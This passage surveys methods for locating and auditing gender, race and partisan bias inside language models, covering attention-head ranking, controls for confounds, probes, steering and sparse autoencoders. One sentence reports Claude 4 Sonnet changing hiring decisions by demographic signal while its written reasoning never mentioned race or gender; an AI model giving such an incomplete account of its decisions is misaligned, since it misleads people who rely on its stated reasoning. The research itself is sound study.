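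They also tried two older methods that remove a bias subspace from the whole model's representations instead of from selected heads. In Llama 3, these only lowered the gender score from 72 to about 68. One of them lowered Gemma's score to 52, but it also reduced the language score by 12.5 points. ROBIN's good results in BERT therefore don't guarantee that subspace removal will work well in a larger model.

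The success of the edits also doesn't prove that the bias is located in the feed-forward networks. Chintam and colleagues point to research on factual knowledge in which the locations found by causal tracing, the method behind this search, did not predict where edits would succeed. A bias can enter a model's calculations in one place and be easy to cancel in another. None of the models in these studies has more than 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how concentrated such effects are in the largest current systems.

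### Debiasing changes the ranking

Any repair can also make an earlier ranking of heads out of date. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) applied mediation analysis to versions of the smallest GPT-2 before and after debiasing. One debiasing method, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model further on text with the gendered words swapped. Jeoung and Diesner also fine-tuned some versions on Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows where the three most influential heads were.

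| Version of GPT-2 | Layers of the top three heads |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Trained on text with swapped genders | 1 and 5 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 10 |
| Both | 0 |

An auditor who monitored only the top-ranked heads from the original model could miss the most influential heads in the debiased version. In the version trained on swapped text, attention to occupations also differed more between pronouns. Given a sentence about a driver and a housekeeper that ended in "she" or "he", head 10 in layer 5 gave part of the word "housekeeper" a weight of about 0.5 with one pronoun and 0.2 with the other. A model can therefore show a large difference in attention after debiasing, perhaps even when the debiasing succeeded.

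Whether training on swapped text reduced bias depends on the measure. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 55.0, slightly closer to neutral, but on one SEAT test the association between gender and the tested words rose from about zero to 0.86.

The ranking is somewhat uncertain. Jeoung and Diesner found the original model's top heads in layer 0, while Vig and colleagues, who also used WinoBias sentences, had found them in layers 4 and 5 of the same model. Some of the differences between the versions could therefore come from the choice of sentences or details of the procedure. Before attributing a change in the ranking to debiasing, an auditor should repeat the ranking on the original model with different sentences to see how much it changes.

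## Checking whether a located head really carries bias

If an auditor ranks a model's heads by a bias score, switches off the top ten and sees the measured bias fall, those heads still may not carry bias. The score may have picked them for something that merely accompanies biased answers, such as their length, or the measured bias may have fallen because the damaged model now writes nonsense. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam tested a method called DiffHeads for both problems and nearly drew a wrong conclusion.

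### How DiffHeads finds its heads

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing two ways of prompting models with questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." One prompt told the model to answer without any reasoning, and the other added "Let's think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting). Another language model labelled each answer fair if it was a refusal and unfair if it chose a group. Across eight models, an average of 51.8% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.4% of step-by-step answers.

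Their explanation is that a few heads near the end of the model hold stereotyped associations. These heads are supposed to be active when the model answers at once and mostly dormant when it reasons first. To find them, DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output points in the direction of the answer the model gave:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[(W_O z_r)\cdot \bar v\,\right]_+^2$$

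Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $z_r$ is the head's result at token $r$ before the output projection, and $\bar v$ is a reference vector built from the answer's own tokens. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative numbers into zero. If the dot products at three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, the score is (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.7.

DiffHeads calculates these scores separately for unfair and fair answers and standardises them within each layer. The bias heads are those that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. DiffHeads then sets their outputs to zero whenever the model runs. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were unfair, for single questions and for questions split over two turns of a conversation.

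| Model and format | Original | Random heads off | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

Switching off random heads did not produce these large reductions. The method also lowered accuracy, though Han and colleagues describe it as harmless to the model's usefulness. Llama's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.1% on a general knowledge test and from 86.3% to 82.1% on school mathematics. Qwen lost about two points on each.

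The evidence for dormant heads is weaker. In a preliminary test on Qwen's last layer, switching off the bias heads changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points with direct prompts and up to 60 with step-by-step prompts. If those heads were dormant during step-by-step reasoning, switching them off should have had less effect there. The test also recorded only the size of each change, not its direction, but the paper's text describes the changes as increases in unfairness.

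### A rival explanation

Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models, with 60 questions in each style and a persona that encouraged the models to pick a side. Both models were unfair more often when they answered directly than when they reasoned step by step. Among the answers Alam could classify, 80% of Qwen's direct answers and 22.5% of its step-by-step answers were unfair, compared with 78% and 17% for Llama. Alam still had to test whether the selected heads contributed to this difference.

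Declining to choose between two groups usually takes more words than choosing. Qwen's unfair answers averaged about 35 tokens and its fair ones 105, so a score that separates unfair from fair answers might simply find heads that respond to short answers. To check this, Alam used the same scores to build a second map of the heads, this time ignoring fairness and comparing answers above the median length with those below it.

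The correlation between the two maps across all heads was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. It was negative because the unfair answers were the short ones. In Qwen, nine of the ten heads that ranked highest for bias were also among the ten whose scores dropped most in long answers.

Random noise couldn't explain the match, because separate halves of the data gave nearly the same bias map and shuffling the fairness labels removed that agreement. Using only direct answers and a milder persona brought the correlation to −0.970. Four more checks supported length as the explanation.

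### Breaking the link between length and fairness

All of those checks used answers in which length and fairness were correlated, so none of them could separate the two. Alam therefore added two prompts to the original ones. A verbose prompt asked the model to state its choice and explain it in detail, and a terse prompt asked for one short sentence. The new prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair ones that the original data lacked. Alam kept the same ten heads throughout.

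With all four prompts pooled, length still seemed to explain the score, with a correlation of −0.758. Within each prompt, it mostly did not:

| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Verbose | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| Terse | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Terse answers averaged ten tokens, and their length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. Length hardly varied under this prompt, so this shows that something else affects the score, but not that length never does. The other prompts give stronger evidence. If the head responded to short answers, length and score should correlate negatively under every prompt, but the correlation is positive for step-by-step answers. The average scores don't follow length either. After adjusting for length and fairness, they were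 high for terse answers (about 10 tokens) and step-by-step answers (about 384), and low for verbose ones (about 165).

A pooled correlation can mislead when the groups differ for other reasons. If one prompt produces short answers with high scores and another produces long answers with low scores, the pooled data will show a strong link between length and score even if there is none within either prompt.

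The prompt was the best single predictor of the score. Which of the four prompts produced an answer explained 64% of the variation, compared with 43% for length and 27% for fairness. Length and fairness together explained 52%, and adding the prompt raised this to 78%. The prompts differed in wording, format and where the instruction stood, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

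Alam predicted that the heads would follow length and that the link to fairness would disappear, but both predictions failed. Without the extra prompts, the paper would probably have reported that DiffHeads finds "length heads".

### When a word can stand in for the label

Ruling out length doesn't establish that the heads carry bias, because another variable also correlates closely with the fairness label. The 60 terse answers divide as follows.

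| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no properties agree, with 1 meaning that they always do. Here it is

$$\phi = \frac{47 \times 12 - 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{47 \times 13 \times 48 \times 12}} \approx 0.95$$

Part of this agreement is true by definition, since Alam's labelling rule counts an answer as unfair only if it names a group. The rest arises because models refuse briefly, with phrases such as "not determined by gender" that mention neither men nor women. A head that responds to the word "men" would therefore get almost the same scores as a head that carries a stereotype about men. Length and group names together explain 53% of the variation in the score, and length and fairness explain 55%, so the statistics can't separate the two kinds of head.

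This is a case of non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, though a different test might. Alam suggests comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of answers. An auditor could include refusals that name both groups, such as "Neither men nor women are more trustworthy", so that a group's name no longer reveals the label.

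### Switching off the chosen heads

A score with an uncertain meaning could still find useful heads, so Alam also tested what happens without them. The test used 80 new questions about eight pairs of groups and ten traits. The DiffHeads paper doesn't specify whether the reference vector comes from the model's final layer or from the head's own layer. Alam tried both, and in Qwen the two versions shared only two of their ten heads.

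| Model | Layer of the reference vector | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unusable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen | The head's own | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 of 80 |
| Llama | The head's own | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 of 80 |
| Llama | Final | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 of 80 |

Outside the last row, where the model often failed to produce a usable answer, no chosen set reduced unfairness. In the second row, eight refusals became choices and no choices became refusals. Chance would rarely produce such a one-sided split (p = 0.008), so switching off these "bias heads" apparently made Qwen more willing to pick a group.

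Failing to find an expected effect is informative only if the procedure could have detected one. The same problem arises in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studied models of gene activity. Removing heads that seemed to track how genes regulate each other did not reduce performance. Alam notes that the study had no positive control, meaning a case in which the procedure should detect an effect.

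As a positive control, Alam switched off the opposite set of heads, those that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 refusals into choices in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and turned no choices into refusals. When Alam chose the opposite set with the other reference vector, the changes split 8 to 1 in Qwen and 16 to 0 in Llama. The procedure can therefore detect a change in behaviour at this scale.

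Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads in each model. Each set had the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set, because heads in different layers can differ in general importance. Among the sets that left the model usable, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. In Qwen, two random sets turned eight or nine unfair answers into refusals and no refusals into unfair answers. Either set would have looked like a success if a researcher had selected it with a bias score. Other studies of bias heads report no random sets, one, or the best of several, and the result for a single set could fall anywhere in these ranges.

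The random sets also weaken the positive control. In Qwen, three of the nine usable random sets turned between 12 and 19 refusals into choices, more than the opposite set did. The opposite set shows that the procedure can detect lost refusals, but not that the DiffHeads score is good at finding the heads responsible for them. The evidence for the score is stronger in Llama, where the opposite set fell outside the range of the random sets.

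All these effects are much smaller than the effect of the prompt. On a separate set of 61 questions for Qwen, removing the persona cut the share of unfair answers from 97% to 18%.

### Broken answers that count as fair

In the last row of the ablation results, unfairness fell by 12.7 points, the only drop among the chosen sets. But 25 of the 80 answers (31%) were unusable. Alam excluded any result with more than 20% unusable answers, so this one didn't count as a success.

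The size of such a drop depends on whether the auditor divides by all answers or only the usable ones. In an earlier test with 100 questions, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers. After Alam switched off a random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 unusable ones that fitted neither category. Unfair answers made up 97.6% of the 82 usable ones, which is practically unchanged. Dividing by all 100 gives 80%, an apparent 18-point improvement that comes entirely from counting unusable answers as fair. Alam made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

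Leaving out the unusable answers isn't always enough. The Llama result already excludes them, and 32 of the 55 usable answers (58.2%) were unfair. The questions that still get a usable answer may differ from those that don't, and a model that has lost its fluency may produce garbled sentences that get counted as refusals. In the 100-question test, Alam found phrases like "People from the the north" in answers that the labelling rule had classed as noncommittal.

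This could have affected the original DiffHeads results too. The judge in Han and colleagues' preprint had to label every answer fair or unfair, with no category for broken text, and the unfairness score is a share of all prompts. There is no direct evidence that broken answers caused the reductions. Llama still solved 82% of the mathematics problems, so it had not stopped working in general. But it could still have produced broken text on the bias test, so those are the answers to inspect.

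### Six checks for a located head

An auditor who has found a set of suspect heads can apply the following checks, most of them based on Alam's recommendations.

1. Build a rival map from the same data, sorting the texts by length, prompt or group names instead of by the bias label. This catches a score that could just as well be measuring something else. It can't identify what the score does measure, as the correlation of −0.950 showed.
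2. Break the link between the label and its rival with new prompts, and keep the heads fixed. This catches a confound that the first check missed, or one that it wrongly blamed.
3. Switch off at least ten random sets of heads, matched by layer, and report the whole range. This catches effects that almost any set of heads would produce.
4. Include a positive control, and confirm that the intervention changes the model's output at all. This catches a procedure that could never have found an effect. In one of Alam's early runs, the code had silently stopped switching off the heads, and the result looked exactly like a genuine finding of no effect.
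5. Screen the answers for repeated words, looping phrases and copies of the prompt, and count unusable answers separately. This catches damage that looks like fairness.
6. Judge the outcome with a measure that played no part in choosing the heads. This catches circular reasoning. In DiffHeads, the same kind of fairness label selects the heads and evaluates their removal, so heads that only affect how the model phrases its answers could pass both stages.

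Ten random sets of heads are enough to show how much results vary by chance, but not for a conventional significance test. If the chosen set reduces bias more than all $m$ random sets, the p-value is $1/(m+1)$, the smallest possible. With ten sets that is 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Computing time is rarely a good reason for using only one random set. Alam estimates that the whole study took less than 40 hours on a single GPU from a free online service.

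### Limits of the re-examination

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* is a preprint by a single author, Alam, who also did all the human labelling. Alam chose the heads with 60 questions, while Han and colleagues drew on a pool of 2,516. The studies also used different questions and labelled the answers differently. Alam tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compressed both to 4-bit precision, which may affect the scores. Alam acknowledges that these differences could explain part of the failure to reproduce the original result.

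The DiffHeads paper also doesn't state how many heads to select, and one of its equations contradicts the text on how to select them. Alam didn't compare the new code with the original, so a third interpretation of the paper might lead to different heads and work better.

The labelling rule is another weak point because it uses only the first 250 characters of each answer. It matched Alam's judgement for 91% of answers within that limit and 70% of longer ones, and switching off the chosen heads more than doubled the length of the answers. Correcting for these errors would make the chosen heads look slightly worse, but the correction is based on very few answers.

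If the results hold up, they show that this procedure hasn't established which attention heads carry bias. Some heads may still carry it, and Alam doesn't claim otherwise.

### How far the critique reaches matched pairs

Most methods for finding bias heads, including ROBIN and mediation analysis, use matched pairs rather than free answers. Both texts in a pair have the same form, so length can't be the confound. But Alam argues that matched pairs have their own version of the group-name problem. If only the pronoun differs, the attribute under test can't be separated from the word "she".

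This part of the critique rests on argument alone, since Alam ran no experiments on matched pairs. It applies most strongly to scores like ROBIN's, which measure any reaction to the swap, including ordinary pronoun processing. It applies less to mediation analysis when that measures whether "she" makes the model favour the nurse over the farmer, because the outcome then depends on the occupations too.

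To separate heads that carry the stereotype from heads that handle pronouns in general, an auditor could rank the heads on pairs about nurses and engineers, then again on pairs about people whose jobs have no strong gender association. Heads that rank high in both probably handle pronouns in general, while those that rank high only in the first are better candidates for carrying the stereotype. The checks with random sets, positive controls and a separate final measure work for matched pairs without changes.

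### Many explanations for one small network

Better data might separate a stereotype from a group's name, but more than one explanation can still fit even with complete information about a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by listing the possible explanations for networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

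A network can compute XOR in many ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". An auditor might expect to find out which method the network uses by looking inside it.

Méloux and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. They found 85, and the neurons in each circuit fitted an average of about 536 different combinations of logical steps. They then started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even after interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

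The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These are toy networks rather than transformers, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why. So if an audit finds ten attention heads that seem to account for a bias, a different ten might account for it too.

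An auditor who only wants a repair that works on new inputs can test the repair directly, and it doesn't matter whether changing other heads would have worked as well. But claiming to have found where the bias is located requires evidence that changing other heads would not have worked as well.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

A method can even produce explanations for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and three colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

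The paper repeats this with a BERT model whose weights were random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its internal values for signs of whether each review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, though none would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. A simple classifier trained on the internal values also did better than chance, since even random weights can preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

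The proposed remedy is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and see how much of the result remains. For DiffHeads, an auditor could run saved answers with fairness labels through the random copy. If the copy's top heads separate fair from unfair answers almost as well as the real model's, the score mostly reflects the words in the answers. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a head carries bias, because a trained model differs from a random one in many ways unrelated to bias. Randomising a single block of the model, or using a copy from partway through training, gives a stricter comparison.

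Interventions have a different weakness, which the paper calls overdetermination. When several parts of a model can each produce the same behaviour, the others may compensate for a deleted one, much as D'Souza suggested for GPT-2. Similarly, the heads chosen in Alam's work might carry a bias that other heads also carry, so switching off ten of them wouldn't reduce it. Switching off larger groups of heads could reveal such backups, but it also makes broken answers more likely.

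## Auditing directions and features inside the model

If many heads contribute to a stereotype, as D'Souza suspected for GPT-2, zeroing one of them may change very little. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to a token's vector along a direction that separates "she" from "he". Zeroing one head lowers the total from 3 to 2.7. Removing the direction from the residual stream eliminates all 3, and the auditor doesn't need to know which heads contributed.

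Auditors use probes to test whether a direction separates two groups, and steering to change the model's vectors along that direction. Sparse autoencoders find candidate directions without labelled groups.

### Finding a direction with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as its input. The auditor runs texts about two groups through the model, saves the vector $h$ for each text at one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

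$$P(\text{group 1} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for one group and low for the other. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction $u$, and $h \cdot u$ is the text's score along it. A simpler method skips the classifier and subtracts one group's average vector from the other's.

BiasLens, a method that Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, uses probes to measure bias without matched pairs. For a concept such as "doctor", it trains a probe at every layer to distinguish sentences about doctors from random web text. It then pushes the model's vectors along the probe directions until each probe is 99.9% confident that the text is about a doctor, and records how the model's final-layer features change. Doing the same for "male" and "female" gives three vectors of changes, $C$, and the bias score

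$$\left|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\right|$$

The scores agreed with older bias measures (rank correlation above 0.85), but because they use an absolute value, they don't show which gender the model associates with doctors. The probes may also partly detect machine-written style, because GPT-4o wrote all the sentences about the concepts.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Any model that processes names will have different vectors for different names, whether or not those differences affect its decisions. In the dead salmon paper, a classifier did better than chance even on a BERT with random weights.

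### Adding and removing a direction

To find out whether the information matters, an auditor can change it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and projection removes whatever lies along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha u, \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, their dot product is 3, so removing the direction $u$ from $h$ leaves (0, 4). Adding $u$ to the original $h$ with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4). ROBIN removes directions in a similar way inside selected heads.

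Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If texts about men average 2 along the direction and texts about women average 6, removing the direction gives every text a value outside the usual range of both groups. Affine editing instead moves every text to the midpoint $b$ between the two averages:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $b$ is 4, so (3, 4) becomes (4, 4).

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

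In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied affine editing to models making hiring decisions. They asked models whether to interview IT candidates and gave them real CVs with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With short prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. Adding Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points.

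These racial gaps all favoured Black candidates, and the gender gaps favoured women. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different gaps.

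For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic decision prompts, then applied the affine edit to every token in every layer. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. The edit also worked on CVs that signalled race only through membership of an alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models were using the race direction, because the researchers had computed it without any information about colleges.

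The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

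Karvonen and Marks chose the affine edit because plain removal left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They say that the changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in the last row. If two equally large groups have different acceptance rates, raising the lower rate to match the higher one raises the overall rate by half the gap. The rise would therefore require a gap of 27 points, and the largest gap they report is 15. The edit seems to have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general.

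### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes and averages only find directions for concepts that the auditor has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text, so it is also useful for open-ended searches. Its encoder turns a vector $h$ into feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \phi(W h + b_e), \qquad h \approx b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

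Here $\phi$ is a function that sets most activations to zero, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants, and $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. To name a feature, the auditor reads the texts with the highest values of $z_i$ and looks for what they have in common.

The names given to features can be quite loose, and a "marriage feature" may often respond to other topics. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters. They used 665 short labelled prompts to match the model's features to eleven concepts, such as marriage, class and female gender. They scored the matches by average precision, which is 1 if a feature ranks every prompt with its concept above every prompt without it. The average for each layer was between 0.22 and 0.27, although a few features scored above 0.55.

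Even an accurate name doesn't show how a feature affects the model's answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the most active neurons on 54 moral prompts and counted those with ethics-related descriptions. These made up about 5% of the most active neurons in every set of prompts, but ranked higher in trolley dilemmas, where the model must choose between one life and five. The researchers caution that neither the share nor the ranking measures how much these neurons contribute to the answer, and that only an intervention could establish this.

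Karvonen and Marks also tried to use these features to predict which models would become biased in realistic prompts. Models in which more race and gender features influenced the decision tended to show larger gaps on those prompts. But Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion, because they had tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

### Steering through four simulated decisions

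Steering can also serve as the audit itself. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) propose removing explicit mentions of gender or race from the test prompts, or making them neutral, then steering the model to vary the attribute internally and measuring how much its decision changes.

They compute the gender direction from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes, and the race direction from sentences in African American and mainstream White English. Each sentence counts in proportion to how strongly the model associates it with one of the groups. At the chosen layer, the intervention is

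$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the scaled direction, $\hat v$ is the same direction with length 1, and $\rho$ is how far $h$ already lies along it, measured from the average of neutral texts. The coefficient $\lambda$ goes from −1 (masculine or White) to 1 (feminine or Black) in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs. To avoid pushing too far, they scale $v$ so that this range matches the strength of the signal in a separate set of texts.

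The four tasks were judging defendants from a statement they had made, classifying 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, deciding on university admissions, and answering medical exam questions. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some were specialised for law, finance or medicine. In admissions and medicine, most models showed gaps of less than 1 percentage point in ordinary output tests, and the steering scores were similarly low. Cyberey and colleagues included these two tasks to show that their method doesn't find bias everywhere.

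The two methods disagreed more in credit scoring. Negative numbers in the table mean the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks.

| Model | Output test, gender stated | Output test, names used by one sex | Steering, stereotype sentences | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
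| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

The last column uses a gender direction from a different set of texts, which are labeled with the writer's gender. People wrote these texts both as themselves and in the voice of another racial identity.

Stating the applicant's gender hardly changed Llama's ratings, but steering did. Cyberey and colleagues then replaced the stated gender with first names given almost only to girls or only to boys, and the gap in the outputs grew to 4.26 points. Because names are ordinary inputs, this is their strongest evidence that steering had pointed to a real gap that the original output test missed. Names also reversed the result for Fin-Llama3, bringing it into line with steering. They had no such effect in Qwen, where stating the gender produced a larger gap than the names did.

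A steering score is a slope that measures the change in output per unit of $\lambda$, so it isn't in the same units as an output gap. Moving $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 changes the output by about twice the score. A score of 5 doesn't mean that the outputs for men and women will differ by 5 points in use.

In the judicial task, Saul-7B, a model for legal text, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream White English. Its steering score was 19.7, but only 4.6 with the race direction from the identity texts. Cyberey and colleagues note that the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. Both scores indicate more convictions, but 19.7 depends too much on the method to be treated as the size of the bias.

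When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues see this as a sign that output tests are unreliable. The models may instead respond differently to a stated race than to a dialect. If so, both results are correct, and an auditor should report both, since a real case file could contain either signal.

Steering might also disturb information unrelated to gender. To check, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in credit ratings came from each of the other variables, such as credit history and length of employment. For the five most important variables, these shares changed by at most 0.01 under steering and by up to 0.07 when names were added. Steering is therefore unlikely to have damaged the model generally. However, a direction taken from stereotyped sentences may include traits such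 as caution or warmth, which could affect a credit rating even when gender itself doesn't.

### Mortgage applications with equal approval rates

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name. The model's outputs looked fair from the start. It approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% with typically Black names. Changing the name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other.

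They then averaged the difference between the two vectors in each pair at the last token, where the model makes its decision. This average difference, $\mu$, had a length near 0 in the first layer, about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer and about 8 in the final one. The researchers describe this as an amplified racial signal that the model suppresses at the end. However, at layers 24 and 46, $\mu$ was about 1% as long as the vectors for whole applications.

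To test whether the difference could influence decisions, they added $\alpha\mu$ to the model's activations for applications with White names, or subtracted it for those with Black names, with $\alpha$ up to 40. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 of the White-named applications. Steering these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of them into denials at the highest setting. Steering Black-named applications towards the White average had much less effect. In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering was instead most effective on Black-named applications, so the results don't suggest that all models share one hidden prejudice.

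The size of the push is a serious problem for this experiment. Changing the name moves the vector by $\mu$ on average, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. The original 1,500 pairs had already tested a push of about that strength, and the approval rates stayed the same. At $\alpha = 40$, the push is about 40% of the size of the whole vector, which a change of name would not normally produce.

In the first of two controls, Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, which turned all 32 approvals into denials at $\alpha = 10$. They conclude that the late difference still contains information relevant to the decision and isn't just accumulated noise. But the layer 46 vector is also longer than the layer 24 vector, so the same $\alpha$ makes a larger change to the activations.

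The other control computed the difference from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions. Short vectors are expected here, because random differences between White names tend to cancel out when averaged. The steering formula doesn't correct for length, so scaling the same-race vector to the length of $\mu$ would make the comparison fairer.

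Steering also has to leave the model working. The researchers restricted the model's answers to A (approve) and B (deny), so even a badly disrupted model would produce a decision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probability of A and B before this restriction fell below one half at the layers where steering had an effect. The researchers treated that output as incoherent and drew no conclusion about whether Llama resists steering.

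Sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma had no features recognisably about race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. A difference of 1% could also be lost in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. An auditor who relied on named features would have found nothing. Evidence from ordinary inputs was more worrying, since some rewritten instructions that never asked for racial discrimination produced large approval gaps.

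### Partisan directions before and after post-training

The mortgage study doesn't show how a model comes to have fair outputs but different internal vectors for different groups. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, using political partisanship as the example. Tam trained a probe on the post-trained version's vectors for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

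Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured their vectors along the probe's direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and it often continued the sentence by arguing for one side. The post-trained model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and it listed several perspectives.

Using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, Tam identified five features with clear policy content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These features were occasionally active in the base model but were zero on all 84 prompts in the post-trained model. When Tam added the direction for one of these features to the residual stream, the base model's text changed. With the anti-Biden direction added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally.

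Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place and cut its connection to the text. The evidence for this is mixed:

- Because the probe learned its direction from the post-trained model only, the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, as Tam acknowledges. The narrower range of scores is therefore hard to interpret.
- The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input, so a value of zero can mean that a feature ranked 65th.
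- Tam notes that steering shifts the partisan score equally in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the internal representation still responds. But adding a fixed vector changes a dot product by a fixed amount in any model, so the equal shift is just arithmetic.
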